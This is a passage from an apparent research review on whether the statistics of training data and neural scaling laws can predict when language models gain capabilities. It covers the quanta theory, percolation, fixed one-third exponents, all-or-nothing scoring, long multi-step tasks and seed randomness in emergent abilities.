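If the frequency estimate was ten times too high, the skill arrives at 10 trillion tokens instead. If parameters grow in proportion to data, the model is also ten times larger, so compute rises a hundredfold, to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the recent growth rate of training compute, developers would reach that level nearly three years later than forecast. An error in τ has the same effect. Both numbers here are invented for illustration.

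A forecast relative to a known skill is more promising, because τ cancels out. If one skill arrived at 100 billion tokens and a similar skill is ten times rarer, the second should arrive at about a trillion, provided it needs as many examples. Nam and colleagues similarly calibrated their model on one skill and predicted others.

Some skills take more examples to learn than others, however. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) covers artificial data built by applying rules at several levels, much as grammar builds sentences out of phrases. The number of examples needed to learn the task grows exponentially with the number of levels. A model could therefore learn two skills that are equally common in the text at very different scales if one has more levels of structure.

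Repeating the same text may not help much either. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory by treating the amount of unique text, together with the number of parameters, as the limit on how many quanta a model can learn. Ten passes over the same 100 billion tokens would then help less than the trillion tokens in the example.

The threshold also affects how sharply a skill appears. Hutter's learner needs to see a feature only once, and the chance that it has done so rises from 10% to 90% as the data grows 22-fold. If a skill needs 1,000 examples, the chance of having seen enough rises from 10% to 90% when the data grows by only 8%, because random variation is proportionally much smaller in large counts.

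All this applies to a capability that depends on one quantum. Most useful capabilities probably depend on several, and how suddenly they improve then depends on how far apart those quanta are in frequency. Michaud and colleagues expect a sudden gain if the quanta are close together in the order of learning and gradual progress if they are spread out.

The arrival formula gives a rough test for this. If all the quanta need the same number of examples and add equally to the score, a threefold range in their frequencies spreads the gain over about 3 times the data and 9 times the compute, which barely counts as sudden. A range of more than tenfold spreads the gain over more than a hundredfold increase in compute, which counts as smooth. On this account, testers should worry most about capabilities whose component skills are about equally rare.

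### Skills that wait for other skills

The arrival formula treats each skill as if the model learned it alone. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show why this assumption can fail. They trained a small network on two independent puzzles, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer puzzle would have taken ten times as long to learn if learning time depended on frequency alone, but it took only about twice as long. The network made rapid progress on the rarer puzzle only after it finished learning the common one, a pattern they call the Domino effect.

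The training method seems to be the reason that the delay in learning a rare skill does not grow in proportion to its rarity. Most developers use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the correction to each parameter. In an extreme version, every parameter moves by the same fixed amount at each step, and the gradients determine only the direction. The common skill has the larger gradient, so it determines nearly all the directions until the network has learned it. The network then learns the rare skill with full-size steps. With plain gradient descent, which does not rescale the corrections, the delay did grow in proportion to rarity.

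Liu and colleagues' Domino model takes the extreme case, in which the network learns skills strictly one at a time and spends equally long on each. A skill's arrival time is then proportional to its rank in the list, and the loss falls with the same exponent in training time as in parameters. This prediction fits Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected Chinchilla exponents, which are nearly equal, better than the original quanta theory's prediction does. But when Liu and colleagues trained networks on the 500 puzzles, the best-performing settings mostly gave exponents between the two models' predictions.

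The Domino model undermines the forecast less than the experiment with two puzzles suggests. In a long list of skills with a = 0.083, a skill that is ten times rarer is about 8.4 times further down the list. It would appear 8.4 times later if rank determines the timing and 10 times later if frequency does. The gap between these two predictions is small compared with the likely error in estimating the skill's frequency.

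Prerequisites are a more serious problem. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally common puzzles, where the answer to the third could be worked out from the answers to the first two. The network began to learn the third only after mastering the other two. When the researchers replaced the third puzzle with an equally complex one that shared nothing with the others, the network took much longer to learn it. The prerequisites had therefore delayed the start of learning but greatly reduced the work needed.

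Prerequisites can even reverse the expected order of skills. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the rarest of three skills came first and the most common came last, because each skill depended on the one before it. A forecast for the most common skill based only on its frequency would have been too early. Skills also compete for a model's limited capacity, and so do data sources when a developer mixes them. The arrival formula leaves out both prerequisites and competition.

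### Nobody has a list of quanta

To use the formula, a forecaster must know which quanta a capability requires and how often each one helps. Liu and colleagues say they do not know how to divide language modelling into skills, "let alone obtain statistics about their frequencies". *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that researchers can find quanta only after a model has learned them, and that what they find often does not match skills a person would recognise.

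Counting documents on a topic is a poor way to estimate p, the share of all training tokens that depend on a particular skill. A report on a software vulnerability may run to thousands of tokens, but a model can predict most of them from grammar and general knowledge, and only a few may depend on understanding the attack. A keyword search could easily overestimate p by more than a factor of ten.

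Grouping tokens by their gradients cannot supply the frequency needed to forecast a dangerous capability that no model yet has. The method detects only machinery that a model already has for making predictions, so Michaud and colleagues grouped only tokens that the model already predicted well.

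## Do these theories predict how real language models scale?

Neither theory has predicted a large language model's scaling exponent from its training data alone. More recently, researchers have tried to combine the two theories or replace them with statistics that are easier to measure in text. Others argue that the data do not set the exponent at all.

### One model that contains both theories

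*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) represents every possible input as a point on a grid with many dimensions. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same rule gives the right answer for both, which lets a learner generalise from one to the other. Brill assumes that the format of the data, such as the spelling of words, is unrelated to the structure of the task. The links then look random, and each possible link exists with probability p.

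When p is low, the linked points form many separate clusters. Above a critical value of p, one giant cluster dominates the grid. The separate clusters behave like Michaud and colleagues' quanta, because each has its own rule, and learning that rule lowers the loss in proportion to the cluster's size. The giant cluster behaves like Sharma and Kaplan's single manifold.

According to percolation theory, if the data vary in at least six independent directions, then at the critical point the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to 1/k², and each cluster has an intrinsic dimension of 4. In the notation of the quanta theory, a is then 1, and the data exponent a/(a+1) is 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a data exponent of 0.28 to the Chinchilla models, and Besiroglu and colleagues corrected this to 0.37. Halving the gap between the loss and its floor would take 4 times as much data at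 Brill's exponent of 0.5, about 7 times as much at 0.37, and about 12 times as much at 0.28.

Brill takes the gap to mean that language models could still learn more efficiently, because 0.5 describes an ideal learner. But this makes the prediction hard to refute, since only an exponent above 0.5 would count against it. The prediction for model size is even less definite, because Brill leaves open how a network's capacity grows. The predicted exponent is 1 if capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters and 0.387 if it grows with the network's width. The measured exponent is 0.35.

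Nobody has measured p for text either. Brill argues that the datasets people choose to learn from probably lie near the critical point, because data far below it would be close to random and data far above it would vary in too many directions to learn efficiently. Brill's experiments used simulated clusters and a simple learner that copies from the nearest known point and was told which cluster every point belonged to. The learner's loss followed the predicted curves well, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't show whether text has this structure.

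Brill's most useful conclusion for forecasting is that even a task that depends on a single skill, or quantum, may improve smoothly, although its first improvement can be abrupt. In the model, an ideal learner works on many clusters at once, adding capacity wherever it lowers the loss most, so the error on each cluster shrinks gradually.

Because the dimension is 4, a ReLU network's error on such a cluster falls in inverse proportion to the capacity devoted to it, so going from 10% to 90% success takes roughly 9 times the parameters. If the training text grows in proportion, that requires about 81 times the compute, which is between sudden and smooth. Text could therefore consist of separate skills without producing sudden gains.

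### Two statistics that predict an exponent

In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that earlier tokens help predict the next one, and measure two properties of this effect. They don't need a dimension or a list of skills.

Cagnetta and colleagues use two statistics of text. The first is the uncertainty about the next token given the n tokens before it. As n grows, this uncertainty falls towards a limit, and the amount above the limit is proportional to n^(−γ). The second is the strength of the association between tokens n positions apart. To measure it, they count how often each pair of tokens occurs at that distance, compare the count with chance, and take the strongest pattern in the result. The strength of this pattern is proportional to n^(−β).

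A model can learn to use a token n positions back only if the training text contains enough evidence that the token matters. In D tokens of text, chance alone produces apparent associations with a size proportional to D^(−1/2). A real association stands out if n^(−β) is larger than this, so the longest usable distance is

$$n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The model then predicts about as well as anyone could with n* tokens of context. Putting n* into the formula for the remaining uncertainty gives

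$$L - E \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

This last step assumes that a model quickly learns to exploit each distance once it becomes usable. If the model learned more slowly, that rate would set the exponent instead. Cagnetta and colleagues checked the assumption on TinyStories for distances of up to 12 tokens and found that the loss at each distance approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell.

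For TinyStories, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they measured γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.141 ± 0.025. They then trained models from scratch on larger and larger portions of each corpus.

On TinyStories, the first five points of the learning curve gave an exponent between 0.177 and 0.195, which agrees well with the prediction. All twelve points gave 0.149 to 0.175, which barely reaches the predicted range. On WikiText, all eight points gave 0.147 to 0.161, inside the range. The formula had no free parameters to adjust for a better match.

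Cagnetta and colleagues also ran a test that was harder to pass by luck. On this theory, the loss with n tokens of context begins to fall once the amount of data reaches a value proportional to n^(2β), and it levels off at a height proportional to n^(−γ). When they rescaled the curves for different values of n by these amounts, the curves lined up. The one exception, which is unexplained, is that the curves for LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88.

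This is the strongest evidence so far that measurable properties of text determine an exponent, but it covers a small range. The largest GPT-2-style models had 600 million parameters, and the usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens. With β near 0.9, extending that distance from 30 tokens to 30,000 would take about 250,000 times as much text, and both power laws would have to hold over that whole range. WikiText gives some reason to doubt that they would, because its associations weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens.

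The training also differed from that of large models. The corpora were small, so the models went through the same text many times, with settings from 8 to 20 passes for the GPT-2-style models and up to 64 for the LLaMA-style ones. A researcher can find β by counting pairs of tokens, but simple counting doesn't work for γ because long passages almost never recur. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Several network designs gave consistent values, so γ seems to be a property of the text, but a forecaster would still have to train one good model to find it.

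Havrilla and Liao also trained on TinyStories, and none of their measured exponents exceeded 0.15. Another laboratory measured 0.18 on the same corpus, so the exponent must depend partly on the training or the fitting.

### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the scaling exponents of current language models come from how the networks are built and trained, so the data would change only the coefficients. They divide the loss above the floor into parts that depend on training time, network width and network depth.

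The argument about time concerns softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. A network has to spread its scores far apart to put nearly all the probability on one token. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse training when the right answer is usually one clear token and the spread of the scores, s, is already large but still far below the ideal. The loss is then proportional to 1/s, and s grows at a rate proportional to 1/s². This means s grows as the cube root of training time t, so the loss falls as t^(−1/3).

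This calculation doesn't depend on how often words or skills occur, but it does require predictable targets. In small test networks, the loss followed the power law when the correct probabilities were concentrated on a few outputs, but fell almost exponentially when they were spread evenly. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the result to the softmax functions inside attention layers, which determine how much weight the network gives to each earlier token. If a model reads each piece of text only once, training time is proportional to the amount of text, so the data exponent should also be about a third.

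A network's width is the number of values it uses to represent each token. A network of width m has only m perpendicular directions. Language has far more features than that, so the network stores them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to compress and recover up to 10,240 features, and adjusted a training setting to control how many the network kept.

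Some networks kept the most frequent features and dropped the rest, much as a model in the quanta theory does. Their loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, and the exponent depended on those frequencies. Other networks kept every feature, and the features interfered with each other. In networks with m dimensions, this loss fell roughly as 1/m over a wide range of frequency distributions, because the squared overlap between feature directions averages about 1/m. Very steep distributions, however, gave larger exponents.

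Four families of open language models showed the overlapping arrangement, with a fitted width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that the match supports one interpretation of the output layer but does not identify what drives scaling in the rest of the network.

For depth, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that most layers make similar small corrections, whose errors probably average out. The loss then falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers, ℓ. Together the parts give

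$$L = E + \frac{c_t}{t^{1/3}} + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell}$$

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, the parameter count N grows as m³, so the loss terms for width and depth both fall as N^(−1/3). With exponents of 1/3 for both data and parameters, the lowest loss achievable with compute C approaches its floor as C^(−1/6). Halving the gap to the floor then takes 64 times the compute, close to the nearly 50 times implied by Besiroglu and colleagues' fit.

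Liu and Gore tested the formula on three model families. For Pythia, they measured loss at 13 stages of training in eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they let the time exponent vary for four of the models, it was between 0.31 and 0.37. They consider the Pythia evidence on width and depth weaker because the family covers a limited range of sizes. For Chinchilla, they used the reconstructed data and left out runs with too little training text. The Farseer models also fit the two one-third terms, but their width is always proportional to their depth, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

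Most of these fits set the exponents to the predicted values and then show that the curves agree. This makes the theory plausible, but a nearby exponent such as 0.37 might fit equally well. The fits also don't compare otherwise identical models trained on text with different structure, which is necessary to test the central claim.

### Power laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) come closer to that comparison in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They built a random network of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 connections, and generated sequences by stepping from each node to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the network nor the sequences contained a power law. When two-layer transformers were trained to predict the next node, their loss still fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data.

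A scaling law therefore does not require a heavy-tailed list of skills. Sequences of arbitrary nodes also have no obvious manifold, which makes the dimension theory hard to apply. These results support Liu and Gore's view that a power law can arise without a power law in the data, but the exponents are far from one-third.

Barkeshli and colleagues then varied how much their data resembled language. In order of increasing realism, they used text from a model that generated each token based only on the previous one, text from small transformers, and real web pages. The exponent for parameters fell from 0.98 for the simplest text to about 0.5 for the most realistic, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5 throughout. Fixed exponents would therefore describe scaling with data fairly well but scaling with parameters poorly.

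Training choices also affected the parameter exponent on real text. It was about 0.35 under the standard rules for setting a network's initial weights and learning rates. Under a newer set of rules it was about 0.5, though Barkeshli and colleagues call that evidence preliminary.

Other results suggest that the data affects width scaling. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a much simpler predictor, which uses only the previous word and represents each word by a fixed random list of numbers. How its error falls with width depends on how steeply word frequencies fall from common to rare words, and measurements on two text corpora closely matched the predicted curves. But this dependence might not hold for language models, which learn their representations.

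### Are the two sides measuring the same thing?

| Source | Training text | Predicted data exponent | Data exponent in trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brill | Simulated clusters | 0.5 | Not tested on text |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | TinyStories, many passes | 0.185 | 0.149 to 0.195 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | WikiText, many passes | 0.141 | 0.132 to 0.169 |
| Liu and Gore | Large corpora, about one pass | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 (Pythia, by training time); 0.366 (Chinchilla, corrected fit) |
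| Barkeshli and colleagues | Real and simplified language, one pass | None | 0.46 to 0.55 |

Part of the disagreement is about what limits learning. Cagnetta and colleagues trained on each corpus until further passes stopped helping, so their exponent describes how much a model can learn from a given amount of text. When a model goes through the text only once, more text also means more training steps. Liu and Gore's exponent describes how quickly those steps reduce the loss, and they argue that large training runs are limited by the number of steps rather than the amount of unique text. Both could be right about their own experiments.

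Liu and Gore offer a different reconciliation. They expect the data to set the exponent early in training, when a model's predictions are spread over many tokens. Later the predictions sharpen, softmax becomes the bottleneck, and the exponent rises to a third. But sharper predictions would not remove Cagnetta and colleagues' limit, which exists because weak associations can't be detected in a small sample of text. If both limits apply to the same model, their contributions to the loss add up, and the one that falls more slowly must eventually dominate. The exponent should then drift down from a third towards 0.14 or 0.19 as the data grow.

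That limit may be less strict than the formula suggests. Cagnetta and colleagues mention artificial data on which convolutional networks, which have a different design from transformers, learn more efficiently than their theory allows. If large transformers can do something similar with real text, the slow contribution might never become visible.

Some of the gap may also come from how the scaling laws were fitted. Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving the floor out of a scaling law can make the exponent appear less than half its true size. Cagnetta and colleagues describe fitting straight lines to the loss on logarithmic axes, which leaves out the floor. Doubling their exponents would bring them close to the Chinchilla range. Their prediction might still hold, since they seem to have estimated γ in the same way, and correcting the fit would probably raise γ too.

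The same correction affects the quanta theory. Michaud and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia from a fit without a floor, and Barkeshli and colleagues find that including a floor nearly doubles the exponent. The quanta theory would then imply that the thousand most used skills account for about two-thirds of all use, instead of just under half.

Even with a floor, one data exponent may not fit models of every size. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, the exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, and the error was about a sixth of that from the standard formula. Using many more adjustable numbers always improves the fit, but such a wide range of exponents is hard to reconcile with a theory that predicts a single fixed value.

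### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could decide between the two predictions by training one network design on several large corpora with very different values of γ and β, in a single pass over each. Artificial text would be useful because researchers can already generate sequences in which they control the two values independently. If the exponent is always a third, a thousandfold increase in text should reduce the loss above the floor tenfold on every corpus. If the exponent is γ/(2β), the same increase should reduce it only 3.6-fold on a corpus where γ/(2β) is 0.185. That difference would be visible even with some error in the estimate of the floor.

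A second set of runs would fix the number of training steps and vary only the share of text that is unique. Repeating varied text should raise the loss only slightly if steps are the bottleneck, but the loss should rise as the unique share shrinks if the text is. Neither Cagnetta and colleagues nor Liu and Gore have run this combination.

*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) treats fixed exponents as the default hypothesis. It proposes that researchers measure what a network has learned about the structure of its task and use that to predict losses they have not yet seen. The most demanding version of this test compares two network designs on two tasks and predicts that whichever design learns faster on one task will learn more slowly on the other. Such a reversal could not happen if exponents were fixed for all tasks.

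### What each outcome would mean for one capability

If the training data determines the exponent, different kinds of text could have different exponents. A developer could measure γ and β on code and on chemistry papers, then estimate how fast a model's loss on each will fall. But each estimate would be an average over a whole domain, and hacking skill is only a small part of what a model needs to predict code.

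However, Cagnetta and colleagues' theory also predicts how much training text a model needs before it begins to use information from n tokens back. This amount is proportional to n^(2β). With β near 0.9, doubling the distance requires about 3.5 times as much text, and going from 100 tokens to 1,000 requires about 63 times as much. An ability that depends on connecting distant lines of a program should therefore appear later than one that needs only neighbouring lines. Researchers could estimate this delay by counting pairs of tokens, without a list of skills. But β describes the strongest associations in the corpus, and a rare skill may depend on much weaker ones, which would take more text to detect.

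If the exponents are fixed, they contain no information about how common any skill is, so forecasters would have to measure the coefficients instead. Suppose the loss on one kind of text follows the one-third law, and an ability becomes useful when this loss falls to a certain level above its floor. If the coefficient doubled, the model would need 8 times as much data to reach that level. With parameters growing in proportion to data, that would take 64 times the compute, or about two and a half years at the recent growth rate of compute. Forecasters would therefore need to know the coefficient quite accurately, but Liu and Gore say that how coefficients depend on the data has yet to be worked out.

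Fixed exponents would also favour smooth gains if they applied to each ability separately. If failures followed the one-third law, a ninefold drop would take 729 times the data. Superposition similarly suggests smooth gains with model size. A network that stores every feature in overlapping directions can represent rare features even when it is too narrow to give each one its own direction, and the interference between features shrinks a little with each increase in width.

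But even if the average loss has a fixed exponent, its components can follow different laws. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* found that models learned tokens at different times even though the total loss fell smoothly. The data could still determine those times. In the quanta theory, for example, the formula for the scale at which a model learns a skill does not include the exponent of the overall loss.

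## When do scoring, chance or long tasks make gains look sudden?

A test score can jump even if nothing in the training data made the model learn suddenly. The test may give no credit for partly correct answers, the task may require many correct steps in a row, or one training run may have gone better than the last by chance. Forecasters who use training data to predict capabilities have to separate these causes from the model's learning.

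### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps come from the choice of score. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer, λ, falls steadily as a power law in scale. The model then gives each correct token a probability of e^(−λ). If a test accepts an answer only when all T tokens are right, and errors on different tokens are independent, then

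$$\text{accuracy} = \left(e^{-\lambda}\right)^{T} = e^{-T\lambda}$$

Cutting λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of getting each token right from 37% to 90%, and raises accuracy on a five-token answer from 0.7% to 61%.

To test this, they scored GPT-3-family models' answers to two arithmetic tasks in two ways. When only perfect answers counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped. When they counted the number of tokens to change, add or delete to correct each answer, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

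They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claimed jumps on these tasks appeared under one of two scores, exact match or multiple choice. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo do not claim that real jumps are impossible. Their arithmetic evidence also comes from only four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the second largest, so a smooth line through their scores could miss sudden changes between model sizes.

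Their formula also limits how much scoring can explain. Accuracy rises from 10% to 90% when λ falls about 22-fold, however long the answer is. If λ follows a power law, a longer answer therefore delays the rise without making it steeper on a logarithmic scale. Short answers look smoother mainly because small models already get some of them right.

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% with 13 times the parameters. The formula implies that the loss on the answer tokens fell about 11-fold. In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, the part of the average loss that depends on model size falls only about 2.5-fold over the same range. All-or-nothing scoring can explain why nobody saw the earlier progress, but the models still seem to have learned addition unusually fast.

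### Jumps that survive a change of score

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the pretraining loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models of every size did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

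On the two exam tests, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained. Once the loss fell below it, scores climbed gradually. It was hard to predict where the rise would start, but a tester who noticed the start might still have had time to react.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tracked individual questions across five model families. On one science test, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When they measured that probability relative to the listed wrong answers, the share fell to about 40%.

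A model may raise its probability for the right answer from 1% to 5% and still fail the question, because its probability for a wrong answer has risen to 6%. The Brier score does not solve this problem, since it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. This weakens the earlier paper's suggestion that a continuous score like this is enough to make scaling predictable.

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, objects in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is arbitrary. Many dangerous capabilities are also all-or-nothing, since an exploit that almost works does not open the target system. A smooth score is useful for forecasting only if researchers can use it to predict the all-or-nothing outcome, and Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. On one task, transcribing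 words into phonetic symbols, even the loss had a large kink.

### Fifty steps in a row

Long tasks work like long answers. If a cyberattack takes 50 steps, each step succeeds with the same probability p, and any mistake ends the attempt, then the attack succeeds with probability p⁵⁰. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges this formula to find the length of task that a model completes with probability s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

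| Success per step | Success on 50 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95.5% | 10% | 15 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.8% | 90% | 346 steps |

A gain from 90% to 99% looks modest on a test of single steps, but it takes the attack from almost certain failure to likely success. It also lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long.

Whether this is sudden in terms of compute depends on how fast the errors fall. For success on the whole attack to rise from 10% to 90%, the error rate per step must fall about 21-fold, whereas the same rise on a single step needs only a ninefold fall. If errors fall as a power law in compute, the whole attack therefore takes a larger multiple of compute than the single step. The main effect of the attack's length is to hide early progress. A model that succeeds on 90% of steps has a 60% chance of failing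 all 100 attempts at the attack, in which case the tester would record a success rate of zero.

The steps in a real task are not independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a simple example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying those rates gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 50% if they always succeed or fail together, and zero if each succeeds only when the other fails.

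The error rate also doesn't stay constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of them fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns but were still prone to making more mistakes after earlier ones, while models trained to reason before answering were not.

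In four experiments on two open models, Ruiqi Zhao (2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*) found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, although those steps were the same in both versions. Long prompts accounted for much of the difference. A tester who measures accuracy on each step in isolation and multiplies the results may therefore overestimate success on the whole task.

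*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks got longer, and attributes this to positive correlation between errors. But if one mistake ends the task, correlation by itself raises reliability, because it concentrates the mistakes in fewer attempts. A better explanation would be that steps become harder in longer tasks.

Similar problems affect the time horizon, the testing organisation METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) explained the data by a constant risk of failure per minute of human work. Ord later concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao shows that the curve of success against task length can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because a mixture of easy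 and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a risk that falls within every task.

The unit of measurement can also create jumps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. A small improvement can therefore take a system from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, requires a much larger improvement.

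### Skills that multiply

The steps of a task may also require different skills, which a model learns at different times. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied this with small image generators in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023). They trained a model on a few combinations of shape, colour and size, then asked for combinations it had never seen, such as a small blue triangle. They scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right.

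This score, the product of the three parts, stayed low for most of training and then rose quickly, while a score that added the parts rose gradually. The model learned shape and size early but could not reliably change colours until late, which kept the product low.

Okawa and colleagues describe the effect with a simple model. If a network has a chance p of learning each of n skills at every time step, and never forgets them, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

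$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

For one skill, P rises from 10% to 90% as training time grows 22-fold. For two skills the multiple is about 8, and for ten it is about 3. Combining skills makes the gain steeper here, unlike in the 50-step example, because the chance of still lacking a skill falls exponentially with time, whereas errors that follow a power law shrink more slowly. A forecaster would therefore need to know how models learn each skill before predicting the effect of combining them. The formula also assumes that all the skills are equally easy to learn. If one takes far longer than the rest, it alone determines the curve.

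*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* describes more gradual gains. Arora and Goyal assume that each piece of text requires a random set of skills, and define competence in a skill as the share of comprehension questions a model gets right on texts that need it. They do not assume that errors on different skills are independent. They use a scaling law in which increasing parameters and data tenfold each (100 times the compute) halves the avoidable loss.

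After one such increase, Arora and Goyal's theory guarantees that a model is as competent on pairs of skills as the smaller model was on single skills. After another, it guarantees the same competence on sets of four. Multiplying the success rates for each skill gives the same delay when errors are small, because a task that needs four skills fails about four times as often as a task that needs one. These are minimum guarantees, so real models could improve faster, but Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence".

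Their argument also shows a limit to forecasting from frequencies. With 10,000 skills there are more than 400 trillion sets of four, far too many for any corpus to contain. A model that handles even a tenth of them must have learned to combine skills in ways it never saw. A forecast based on how often a dangerous combination occurs in the training text could therefore badly overestimate the scale at which a model acquires it.

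Gains are smoother still on tasks that mix several levels of difficulty. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) models skills as a network in which links appear as the model grows. Competence at one level rises sharply once most of the skills are connected, but performance on a mixed task is an average of several such curves.

### The same model, trained many times

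Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell the effect of size from luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data.

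At many sizes, the copies split into one group that could handle the longer numbers and another that mostly could not. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful copies grew gradually. The main exception was the abrupt appearance of a group of successful copies at three layers, well before most copies could do the task. No copy with fewer layers succeeded.

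Scoring does not explain the two groups, which remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. Earlier work on attention patterns had also found that some copies of a model learn a task while others of the same size fail.

Researchers took a pretrained Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached at least the 25% that guessing would give. Above 20%, all copies reached at least 25%. A model three times the size needed a much smaller share of MMLU questions.

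The mixing ratio thus changed the odds of success much as model size did, so the data clearly plays a role. But the groups differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so the experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. Nobody has repeated it by training large models from scratch.

Chance can make a single curve misleading. Suppose a model's probability of learning a skill rises steadily over five sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success. In most other cases the skill appears, disappears and returns. A clean jump could fall between any two neighbouring sizes, so its position is weak evidence of the scale at which the skill becomes possible.

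### Telling the causes apart

Continuous scores can show progress that a strict test would miss. When a question has one correct answer, testers can record that answer's log-probability before comparing it with the wrong options. An exploit or a laboratory plan can take many valid forms, so the probability of one reference text is a poor guide, and it is more practical to give credit for verified intermediate goals. Testers should still report complete successes and make enough attempts to detect rare ones. If a model succeeds 0.5% of the time, testers need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) relies on repeated sampling, though for tasks with sudden gains it fitted the curves only after the results were known.

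For long tasks, testers can score each step twice, once from a correct starting point and once within the full task. If success from a correct start improves steadily while full-task success jumps, accumulated errors are a likely cause of the jump. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) applied a similar check to 19 models. Trends from the weaker models predicted the stronger models' performance on every intermediate step but not on the last, which was simple division. The paper suggests accumulated errors as the cause, since the ability to divide is probably not limited to large models.

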